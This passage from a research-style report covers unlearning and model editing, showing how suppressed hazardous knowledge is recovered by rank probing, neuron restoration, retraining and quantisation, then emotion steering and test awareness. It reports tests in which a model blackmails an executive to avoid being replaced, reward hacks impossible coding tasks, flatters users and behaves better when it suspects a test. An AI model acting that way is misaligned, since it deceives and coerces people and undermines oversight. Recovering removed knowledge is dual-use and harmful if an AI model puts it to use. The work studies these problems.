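| Latent Knowledge Scalpel | Other answers unchanged | 78.0 | 78.8 | 73.7 |

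After thousands of edits, MEMIT and AlphaEdit also substantially damaged performance on maths, sentiment classification and inference. Liu, Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that editing 10,000 facts simultaneously still worked in Llama-3-8B. The two teams used different models and sets of facts, and nobody has established which difference explains the disagreement.

### Repairs and their limits

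AlphaEdit tries to confine each edit to directions that existing knowledge does not use, known as the null space of K₀. In the two-neuron example, it would protect the first neuron's axis and put the whole correction on the second. The edited key (1, 1) would still receive all of the correction, and the common key (1, 0) none. In a real model almost every direction is used to some extent, so AlphaEdit treats directions whose use falls below a threshold as free. Suresh and Hariharan point out that the guarantee covers only the fixed sample from which the method computed those directions.

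*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few dozen directions exceed this projection's default threshold, and that switching the projection off barely changed the results. AlphaEdit's stability came mainly from a separate penalty on large updates. Lowering the threshold protected neighbouring facts better but made the edits fail more often, because some of the removed directions were also needed for the new facts.

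FisherEdit therefore drops the projection and penalises changes to sensitive weights:

minimise ‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σ F_ij Δ_ij²

R holds the residuals of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. F_ij is the squared sensitivity of the model's error to weight ij, averaged over 1,000 exam questions. In Llama-3-8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000, a smaller increase than under AlphaEdit. Replacing F with equal penalties on all weights lowered the score for neighbouring facts from 75.7% to 72.2%, so the sensitivity measure helps modestly.

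The tests stopped at 1,000 edits, where 99.8% of AlphaEdit's edits still succeeded, so they can't show whether FisherEdit avoids the later collapse. FisherEdit also did worse on Ripple, a benchmark for the wider effects of an edit. On Ripple, 97.3% of its edits to Olmo-3-7B succeeded, but it scored only 42.3% for leaving other facts unchanged, compared with 73.3% on a more standard benchmark.

Liu, Gu and colleagues propose a repair called SPHERE, which removes the part of each update that lies along the main directions of the weight matrix. It uses the same kind of projection that deletes a direction from a model, but applies it to the edit instead of the weights. After 15,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, 52.9% of the new facts on one benchmark were correct, compared with 4.4% under AlphaEdit alone. The model kept its scores on four general tasks, including maths. But its score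 on neighbouring facts fell from 18.1% before editing to 5.0%, a loss that the general-task scores did not reflect.

Liu, Liu and colleagues later added SPHERE and three similar repairs to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits. The repairs delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. This was a harder test than SPHERE's original one because the underlying method was weaker and the researchers edited one fact at a time.

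ManiEdit combines a penalty on disturbing ordinary text with a constraint that steers each update away from the keys of earlier edits. The constraint cut the typical effect on earlier keys from 9 times the effect on new keys to 0.3 times. After 500 passages, Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its abilities, though its MMLU score fell from 70.4% to 64.9%. The number of further edits is limited because each new key can use up one more direction. The 500 edits involved 1,427 keys in a space of 18,944 dimensions, and at that rate the unused directions could run out after about 6,600 edits.

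After every edit, the method from Liu, Liu and colleagues updates the weights to match what a single calculation over all the edits so far would give. The match is exact only if the edited layers don't affect one another's keys, but the results held up well. In Qwen3-8B, 91.3% of edits still worked after 10,000 edits, and its MMLU score fell only from 72.5% at 1,000 edits to 70.5% at 10,000. However, reworded questions produced the new answer only 49.0% of the time, and the score for unrelated facts fell by about a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. The method also needs the original weights to calculate the residuals, which is another reason for developers to keep a saved copy.

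The favourable results for SPHERE, FisherEdit, ManiEdit and the method from Liu, Liu and colleagues come from the teams that developed these methods, and each team used a short list of tasks. Neither the six general tests for FisherEdit nor the six for ManiEdit include a dedicated test of arithmetic, which Goodfire's edit unexpectedly damaged. Newer papers have repeatedly found that earlier repairs fail under longer or harder sequences of edits, and outside researchers have not yet tested the newest repairs in this way.

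Latent Knowledge Scalpel leaves the model's weights unchanged, so edits don't accumulate in them. When a prompt contains the name of an edited subject, a small separate network replaces the model's internal vector for that name at one layer. Developers can undo the change by switching the network off. But the method finds names by matching their spelling, so it may miss a subject that the prompt describes without naming. The model can then give the old answer, because the old fact is still in the weights.

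## Is a removed ability gone or only hidden?

A model can stop giving an answer because its weights no longer hold the information (erasure), or because they still hold it but something keeps it from reaching the output (suppression). Both look the same on a test that only scores answers, but only erasure meets the first condition for a safe change, which is that the target function is gone.

Researchers test whether a removed ability is gone or only hidden by changing the model or the form of the question without supplying the missing information. If the right answers come back, the information must still have been in the weights.

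### A low score and a high rank

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public checkpoints (saved copies of models) that had undergone unlearning. They used WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help in a cyberattack. On the usual form of the test, accuracy had fallen towards 25%, the score expected from guessing, while general performance mostly held up.

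The usual multiple-choice test lists four answers under the letters A to D and checks which letter the model picks. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.2. After unlearning, these probabilities might fall to 0.03 and 0.01. The model will now rarely write "Canberra", and its choice of letter may be no better than a guess, but it still ranks the right answer first.

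In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. This is good evidence that much of the knowledge survived, but some right answers may have ranked first only because of their wording, which can make them more probable than the wrong ones even in a model that never learned the fact. The figure also doesn't show how dangerous the models are, because, as Infobae points out, the study did not test whether any of them could help somebody carry out an attack.

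### How the answers are hidden

Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms. The first resembles a backdoor triggered by text about cybersecurity. After unlearning, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to such text, while their response to other text stays weak. Their output adds noise to the residual stream, which disrupts how the model calculates the answer.

The normalisation step described earlier could explain this. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the signal for the right answer has length 1. If the neurons add noise of length 100 at right angles to the rest, the total length rises to about 100.5. Rescaling shrinks the answer's signal to about a tenth of its usual size. The model still computes the answer, but the signal has little effect on later layers.

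In 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* had already described this mechanism in RMU, a method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. Removing the resulting noise made the model coherent again and recovered a significant proportion, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. The rest may have been erased, or the researchers may not have removed all the noise.

The second mechanism acts near the output, where models seem to suppress an answer they have already computed in their middle layers. It appeared in checkpoints made with gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less probable, and with NPO, SimNPO and TAR. According to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, unlearning amplified a group of neurons that were already active on all text. They became 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times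 more active under TAR. Because these neurons respond to all text, amplifying them would explain the damage to unrelated text mentioned earlier.

The strongest evidence that removed abilities were only hidden came from partial repairs. In some unlearned versions of one tested model, which has about 460,000 neurons, the researchers restored a few dozen neurons to their earlier state, and some of the lost answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

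The restored neurons are probably too few to have brought the knowledge back with them. In the companion study, deleting a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested, so a few dozen could hardly hold the answers to a range of questions. A second repair did not involve restoring neurons. It only subtracted one direction from the model's activations, which cannot teach a model hundreds of facts. On cybersecurity questions, two of the unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations in a common direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%.

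The second repair shows that a checkpoint can still hold the answers even when it ranks the right one first on only 32–47% of questions, which falls short of "most". The nine checkpoints outside the 14 are therefore not all cases of erasure.

Disabling neurons involved in recalling a fact has a different effect from unlearning. When the companion study disabled the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. It gave the answer that best fitted its remaining information, whereas most of the unlearned checkpoints still favoured the original answers.

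An earlier evaluation of eight unlearning methods on the wider WMDP benchmark rated RMU and TAR as robust, but found that changing the prompt could restore accuracy under another method, ELM, to as much as 57.3%. The evaluation relied mainly on prompting the models and reading their internal states, and such tests can miss knowledge they aren't designed to detect. Closer inspection has since found signs that both RMU and TAR suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

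### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing how a model might hide information. They split the facts that an unlearning method should have removed into two parts, retrained the model on the first, and tested it on the second. Learning one of the chosen facts would not help a model guess another, so accuracy on the second part should have stayed low if the method had erased them all.

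The retrained models regained 88% of their original accuracy on information learned in pretraining, according to the abstract listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. That percentage includes lucky guesses. A model that originally scored 80% would return to about 70%, while guessing among four answers would score 25%. Still, none of the methods tested came close to halving accuracy on the second part after retraining, even at settings strong enough to start damaging the model. The methods included RMU and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on text to keep.

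This test may be too strict for connected stories. If a developer removed everything about Harry Potter, the model's remaining knowledge might let it infer most of what was missing once it was given a few facts. This is less of a problem for facts such as the exact years of unrelated events, because a model can't infer one year from another. And if the model can recover removed information by inference, that information is still available to anyone who retrains it.

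A correction to the study provides better support for the test. The researchers had fine-tuned models on a dataset of random names and birthdays, but the original version listed some names twice with different dates. After they fixed this, the test could no longer recover the birthdays, so unlearning seemed to have removed them from the weights. In another experiment, they taught birthdays to one set of layers and ran unlearning only on other layers, which could not have erased them, and the test did recover them. The high recovery for pretrained facts is therefore not an automatic result of retraining.

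The birthdays also show that at least some facts can be erased. These birthdays may have been easy to erase because nothing else in the model depended on them, or because fine-tuning had stored them only shallowly. In either case, a method that erases facts taught by fine-tuning may fail on facts learned in pretraining, which are the ones developers usually want to remove.

Failure to relearn a removed ability is weaker evidence that it is gone than success is that it was only hidden. Some methods train a model to resist retraining, so slow relearning might mean only that the researchers used settings the method was designed to resist. These defences have often failed when other researchers retrained the model differently.

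### Compression

Developers often compress a model before releasing it. One method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that 4-bit quantisation brings back a substantial part of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to have removed.

Compression that rounds a model's weights can undo unlearning. Suppose the permitted values are multiples of 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3, so compression erases the change. Larger changes are more likely to survive.

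A small replication, its author's first research project, extended the result to magnitude pruning. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the right answer about the authors it was supposed to forget.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | 8-bit | 4-bit | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
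| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

A model never trained on these authors scored 0.104, and one trained on them without any unlearning scored 0.992. Every method passed at full precision and at 8 bits but failed at 4 bits. SimNPO held up best at 4 bits, probably because it changed the weights two to four times as much as gradient difference did.

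Pruning worked for a related reason. In the output matrices of the MLP blocks, 76% of the weights that gradient difference had changed most were among the smallest 10% of weights, which pruning deletes first. Deleting them removed much of the suppression but little of the knowledge. Pruning 20% of the weights also raised the model's general usefulness score from 0.465 to 0.637, so a developer who looked only at that score would think pruning had improved the model.

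The exact figures are weak evidence because they come from a beginner's project on one model. The inference from them is still strong, because rounding or deleting weights cannot add a fact to a model, such as where an invented author was born.

### Matching a model that never learned

A natural standard for unlearning is a model trained without the unwanted material. If the unlearned model behaves the same way, there would seem to be nothing left to remove. TOFU bases its main score, Forget Quality, on this standard, measuring how closely the two models' behaviour agrees on questions about the forgotten material.

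In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested whether a high Forget Quality score shows that a model has forgotten. They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about all 200 of TOFU's fictional authors, then compared six ways of making it forget some of them. Two methods work through the prompt without changing the weights, and their Forget Quality fell to nearly zero as the number of authors to forget grew. The other four, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, change the weights, and several of them scored above 0.91.

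The team then had another language model question these four unlearned models, revising each question that failed, and used a separate model to judge how much of the right answer each reply revealed. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of replies revealed some of the information that was supposed to be removed, compared with 87.5% for a model that had not undergone unlearning. Translating the plain questions into seven other languages brought out far less, at 2.95%, so a developer who had tried only translation would have concluded that the information was gone.

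These rates probably overstate how much survived, because a reply counted as a leak if it scored above 0.2, a low threshold. When the researchers checked ten replies by hand, they agreed with the automatic scoring on seven. The sample was also small, with 40 questions about two authors. On the other hand, the models had learned these facts by fine-tuning, which made facts easier to erase in Deeb and Roger's work. The same methods might be worse at removing knowledge learned in pretraining.

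Experiments on small models show that an insufficiently close match on Forget Quality, a statistical comparison, can't be the whole explanation. Researchers trained one model on material to keep and material to forget, and another, the oracle, only on the material to keep. They then fine-tuned the first to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities, after which the two behaved almost identically. But when the researchers taught both models the forgotten skill, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network that had learned to copy the same oracle had no such advantage.

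A simplified calculation shows how a perfect match can leave an ability nearly intact. Suppose earlier layers compute an answer with strength a, and later layers pass it on with strength g, so the output is g × a. Unlearning aims for an output of zero, with a loss of ½(ga)². Training changes the two strengths in proportion to

change in g: −g a²

change in a: −g² a

Suppose a = 10 and g = 1 at the start. The push on g is −100 and the push on a is only −10, although a is ten times larger. Both pushes vanish as g nears zero. If the training steps are very small, a² − g² stays constant at 99, so training ends with g = 0 and a = √99, or about 9.95. The output is then exactly what the developer wanted, but a, the strength of the part that computes the answer, has fallen by only half a percent.

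Relearning then only has to raise g. If the target output returns to 10, the first gradient on g has a magnitude of 10 × 9.95 = 99.5. In a fresh network with a and g both at 0.1, the magnitude is about 1. The unlearned network therefore starts relearning about a hundred times faster, even though the two networks give nearly the same output before retraining.

Real networks have many more than two stages, but the difficulty is the same. Training on outputs stops changing the weights once the outputs are right, and the shortest way to get them right is often a small change near the end of the network. Sondej and Yang claim that methods relying only on ordinary gradient training deactivate abilities without removing them. The birthdays that Deeb and Roger could not recover are an exception, so the claim is better taken as a strong tendency.

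### Distilling into a fresh network

If suppressed abilities remain because the old weights remain, a developer can discard those weights and use distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights has no hidden abilities to retain. If the teacher's outputs never include correct multiplication, for example, the student has little to learn multiplication from.

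In the same experiments, the researchers tried to remove Korean from some models while keeping English, and multiplication and division from others while keeping addition and subtraction. They suppressed the unwanted skill with one of three ordinary unlearning methods, then distilled the resulting model into a fresh network. The distilled networks resisted relearning the skill better than the models they were distilled from, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained from the start without the unwanted data.

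The procedure depends on how well the first step suppresses the ability. RMU suppressed arithmetic poorly, and the student trained from the resulting model relearned it quickly. In another test, the researchers suppressed a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees. The student was easy to retrain to tell them, although a model trained on filtered data would not have been. A teacher's probabilities can carry traces of an ability that don't appear in its answers, and a student can learn from those traces.

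The main disadvantage is the computation needed to teach a new network everything the developer wants to keep. A variant called UNDO needs less. It damages the suppressed model's weights with random noise, then distils only until the model has regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the material to keep. More noise requires longer training but makes the suppressed ability slower to relearn, and the trade-off is roughly linear. One of the researchers estimated that UNDO provides half the robustness of retraining on filtered data for about 30% of the computation, and acknowledged that this is still a lot of computation. UNDO also needs less labelling than filtering, which requires a decision about all of the pretraining text. In the language experiment, the unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of that text.

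In a more realistic test, using Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP benchmark, UNDO consistently slowed relearning, but the researchers had too little data and computation to restore the model's performance fully. They expect large developers, who already distil many of their models, could do better.

### Knowledge shared with harmless topics

Distillation removes abilities that the teacher model's outputs don't demonstrate, but developers still have to decide which abilities to leave out. This is hard in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Suppose a dangerous fact depends on 100 neurons, 60 of which are also used for ordinary programming. Deleting all 100 harms the model's programming ability, while deleting only the other 40 leaves 60 from which retraining may rebuild the fact.

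Shone and Dunlap argue that current benchmarks therefore penalize real erasure. Unlearning methods receive a limited body of text to forget, but the benchmark asks about the topic more widely. A method that erased only what the text contains would score badly because the model could still answer many of the other questions. A method that makes the model produce noise whenever the topic comes up scores better because the model does worse on all the questions. This would explain why the methods with the best scores on the standard test are the ones that behave like backdoors. The researchers suspect that a trained model may be unable to completely forget any cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the text.

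The 23 checkpoints come from particular methods applied to particular open models. As the business magazine Inc. Russia notes, they do not prove that complete removal is impossible for every model. The arithmetic student models lost multiplication and kept addition, although one would expect the two skills to overlap considerably. But these were small models trained for the purpose, and the line between the two skills was clear, unlike the line between attacking a network and testing its defences.

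More precise edits may make removed knowledge harder to relearn. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) removes concepts such as Harry Potter directly from the weights and reports gains in specificity and resistance to relearning. When researchers also erased concepts from the token embeddings, retraining regained up to 33% less accuracy. Guo and colleagues had found a similar benefit from editing the layers that retrieve facts. These methods work best on a well-defined concept or set of facts, and most reduce relearning without preventing it.

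General benchmarks are also poorly suited to measuring the harm. A model could lose much of its knowledge of network defence and still score almost the same on MMLU, which covers dozens of unrelated subjects. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore adds questions from the boundary of the forbidden topic, to detect whether a method destroys useful knowledge next to it. It also reports the highest accuracy that any of several recovery methods achieves, to detect whether the forbidden knowledge is still recoverable.

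Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable module from the start of training would avoid some of the difficulty, but somebody would still have to decide which knowledge belongs there. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. A capable model might also infer a missing fact from the knowledge that remains, in which case erasing the fact would only delay the answer.

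### Where suppression is good enough

Whether hidden knowledge matters depends on who can reach it. If a company runs a model on its own servers, users can question it but can't restore its neurons or prune its weights. Suppression then makes an answer harder to get, and the company can add filters and watch for repeated attempts. The Microsoft results suggest that the company should do both, since persistent questioning alone recovered most of the information about the fictional authors. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model loses part of this protection.

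For a model with downloadable weights, suppression is a poor safeguard against serious misuse. Anyone can retrain or compress such a model, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. Someone may also restore the suppressed knowledge by accident while compressing the model to fit on a laptop. Developers can catch accidental restoration in the compressed versions they release by testing each one first.

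Developers may have to delete personal data and trade secrets from a model, as well as stop it from repeating them. The fact that a model no longer repeats the information doesn't prove that it was deleted. Suppression is usually enough for an outdated fact or an unwanted habit of style, because people have little reason to recover the old version.

Erasing an ability can also support an argument that a model is safe. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a follow-up to the distillation experiments, points out that no one can draw out an ability that doesn't exist. A developer could then argue that a model is unable to cause a certain harm, even if its goals turned out to be bad. For example, a model with no details of how its developer tests it would be less able to behave well only during tests. Suppressing that knowledge would not support the argument, because the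 model might still use it without ever putting it into an answer.

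## What happens when internal states that shape behaviour are suppressed?

Training gives a model internal states that nobody planned, as well as facts and skills. A state here is a direction in the model's activations whose strength varies with the text and affects what the model does next. Researchers have found such directions for desperation, for being tested, and for playing a character other than the usual assistant. A developer may want to suppress a state that leads to bad behaviour. But a state can affect answers on any subject, so suppressing it has less predictable effects than removing a fact.

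### Emotion vectors

In April 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew, Isaac Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of emotion-related directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "desperate" and "proud". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character with that emotion, without using the word itself or a direct synonym. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and computed a vector for each emotion:

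emotion vector = average activations on that emotion's stories − average over all the emotions

The researchers left out the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear. They also projected out the directions that varied most in neutral conversations, since these presumably had little to do with emotion.

The emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. When a user claims to have taken 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in the later layers, although the prompt differs by only one digit. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or Claude. A developer who deleted the "desperate" vector to make Claude safer would therefore probably impair its handling of desperate people. Similar emotions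 have similar vectors, so the deletion would also weaken related emotions, each by a fraction equal to the square of its overlap with "desperate".

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model during a blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone here. They express steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average length.

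| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" (+0.05) | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" (−0.05) | 0% |
| Toward "calm" (+0.05) | 0% |
| Away from "calm" (−0.05) | 66% |

These rates come from a single scenario, but they show that a small push along one direction can greatly increase blackmail or eliminate it. Steering other emotions had less predictable effects. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail. Without steering, the model usually expressed some concern about the ethics of blackmail, even when it went ahead. With less nervousness, it expressed few reservations and confidently argued that blackmail was justified. Nervousness seems to have acted as a restraint here, even though it sounds like something an assistant could do without.

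Blackmail peaked when the researchers steered toward "angry" at a strength of 0.025, then declined as they steered harder. But at 0.1 the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. A test that counted only blackmail would miss these cases. Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion is pleasant is a poor guide to its effect.

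The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. They measured how often it reward hacked, meaning it passed the tests with a trick that defeated their purpose. The rate rose from about 5% when they steered away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1 to about 70% when they steered toward it at the same strength. For "calm", the same change lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

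Steering the model toward "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't. Steering away from these emotions made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely offered other explanations, but with strong steering toward "loving" it suggested that the paintings reflected extraordinary intuition. A developer who added calm to prevent blackmail could make the model worse at correcting delusions.

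### Emotion steering in open models

Researchers have reproduced parts of this in models that anyone can download. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and all of them responded in the expected direction. The experiment measured how active the target emotion became inside the model, so it supports the existence of emotion directions but doesn't test their effect on blackmail. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered along a direction from anger to joy. Three raters who didn't know the direction of steering agreed that the tone changed as intended. Text steered toward joy stayed fluent, while text steered toward anger became incoherent and full of garbled profanity.

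The closest test of the link between desperation and misbehaviour did not reproduce it. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma 3 27B opportunities to misbehave, such as opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. Steering the model toward desperation lowered the misbehaviour rate from 45.0% to 41.1%, and steering it in a random direction of the same size lowered the rate about as much. The researchers used weak steering and consider the result only weak evidence against a causal role.

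Gemma may also be an unusual case. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), Jhaveri and colleagues injected vectors for pleasant and unpleasant states into the middle layer of seven open models. They report that the models' later choices shifted in proportion to the strength of the injection, but that two models, including Gemma 3 27B, showed no robust effect. They also cite an experiment in which steering along a "pain" direction raised the share of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%, while a fear vector of the same size had no such effect. Emotion-like states can therefore affect behaviour in models other than Claude, though which states do so seems to depend on the model.

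### Reducing distress in Gemma

Gemma can produce frustrated replies without any steering. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models impossible puzzles and ordinary requests, then repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. In conversations with seven rejections, over 70% of Gemma 3 27B's runs reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Some replies broke down into apologies, capital letters and rows of sad faces.

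Before post-training, Gemma expressed about as much distress as two other open models, Qwen and OLMo. Post-training reduced expressed distress in those two but increased it in Gemma, which Google presumably did not intend.

Fine-tuning Gemma on 650 calm answers failed, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) worked. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles cut the share of replies scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement carried over to other questions, tones and conversation lengths. The model's scores on tests of maths, science, reasoning, truthfulness and emotional understanding did not fall.

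The removal succeeded by the standard of those tests. The training made a spiral of distress much less likely to begin, but it didn't teach the model to recover from one. When the researchers started the model partway through a highly distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

Distress also affects what a model does. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a test in which Gemma could issue a command to delete itself, but never did so without rejections. Jhaveri and colleagues found that Gemma misbehaved in 64.7% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49.2% after seven neutral replies. Most of the increase came from Gemma opening the forbidden answer key.

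They then compared five kinds of fine-tuning. Three used maths solutions that Gemma narrated in a calm or neutral tone, and two of these added examples of finding and correcting a mistake. The fourth trained a joyful character, and the fifth used documents that presented failure more positively. The researchers gave each version the same conversations, in which the original model had faced seven rejections. They measured frustration in the next reply and used a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, to measure it inside the model. In a separate test, they checked how often each version repaired a damaged step in a maths solution. The table shows changes from the original model.

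| Fine-tuning | Internal frustration (standard deviations) | Frustration in the reply (0–10 scale) | Misbehaviour (percentage points) | Damaged steps repaired (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with error correction | −0.42 | −1.47 | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral narration with error correction | −0.31 | −0.68 | −16.3 | About the same |
| Calm narration alone | −0.32 | −0.77 | −11.7 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
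| Joyful character | −0.66 | −2.02 | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −1.07 | −1.19 | −39.1 | −22.7 |

The two methods that reduced internal frustration most also did the most harm to error correction. The joyful model caught 24.5% of planted errors, down from 40.5%. Frustration may help a model notice that something has gone wrong, or the training may have taught the model to treat mistakes as acceptable. Results from five versions of one model can't show which explanation is right, but the error-correction examples show that a developer can reduce frustration without this damage.

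The fall in misbehaviour is also hard to attribute to reduced frustration, because every version misbehaved less even after neutral conversations. Only the joyful character and the documents about failure reduced the extra misbehaviour that followed rejection.

### Could training teach a model to hide a state?

Anthropic warns that if developers train a model not to express negative emotions, the underlying states may remain and the model may learn to mask them. The habit could then spread to other kinds of concealment, much as narrow training on insecure code produced emergent misalignment. This is a conjecture, since the emotion study did not test it by training a model to hide its emotions.

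Several findings show that a state can affect behaviour without appearing in the text. When steered toward desperation, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheated on a programming task while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Steering it away from "calm" also led to cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. In Gemma, the internal frustration reading predicted misbehaviour, but the frustration visible in the reply did not. An increase of one standard deviation in the internal reading was associated with about 31% higher odds of misbehaviour.

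Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes another example, from training. A feature for panic and anxiety was active when the model wavered between two answers in visible distress. It was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Calm text therefore does not prove that a state is absent. However, none of these gaps between internal states and text is known to result from training against emotional expression, as the conjecture requires.

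The evidence from Gemma suggests instead that DPO changed the model's internal states as well as its wording. Soligo and colleagues found that DPO had little effect when it could change only the last 20 layers, where one would expect a model to adjust its wording. Changing only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as changing all of them. They also ran the original and DPO-trained models on the same distressed conversation and measured how strongly the middle layers pointed toward words for each emotion. Anger in the original averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn, while no negative emotion exceeded 0.2 after DPO.

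This measure is weak because it detects emotions through the words the model is inclined to produce, and the training had made those words less likely. Jhaveri and colleagues used separately trained probes and also found lower readings on identical conversations, along with less misbehaviour. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that these methods did more than change Gemma's tone. Soligo and colleagues caution that Gemma may be unable to manage its outputs strategically, so a more capable model could respond differently.

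A direct test would start with several copies of a capable model. Researchers would penalise expressed distress in some copies, train others to handle setbacks well, and give a third group the same amount of unrelated training. All would then continue identical conversations. New probes for each copy would be necessary, because training might move a state to a different direction and make the old probes miss it. The possible outcomes look different:

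| Result of training | Expressed distress | Internal reading | Misbehaviour linked to distress | Honesty on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State reduced | Falls | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| State masked | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Unchanged |
| State masked, and concealment spreads | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |

The researchers would also have to steer against the remaining state in the apparently masked copies. If their misbehaviour did not change, the probe might be detecting a description of a distressing situation that doesn't affect what the model does.

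### Suppressing awareness of tests

A model's good behaviour can also depend on a state that developers didn't plan. The blackmail study needed an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the scenario as artificial. In 2025, Anthropic examined whether this recognition made the model behave better. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a news article in Transformer, reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for AI safety grew stronger during training. Researchers suppressed these features by steering. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they also used directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as one presenting a scenario as fiction and another presenting it as real. After steering, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

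Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* concludes that awareness of tests influences some of the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. This need not involve deliberate deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. Not all the good behaviour depended on this awareness, because Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as the earlier models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and typically better, under every form of suppression that Anthropic tried.

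Later system cards report a similar pattern. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the Opus 4.6 system card as reporting that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Scores on two tests of biology knowledge did not change, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding its ability when it recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports more cooperation with misuse but little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

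Anthropic gives two readings of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may cooperate with misuse more often in real use, where nothing suggests a test, than in its evaluations. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. The same state would then also be active when a real user asks for something suspicious, and suppressing it would remove a real safeguard and make the model look worse than it is. Measuring the state during real attempts at misuse would help to decide between the two readings.

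Suppose the first reading is right, and a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it recognises a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

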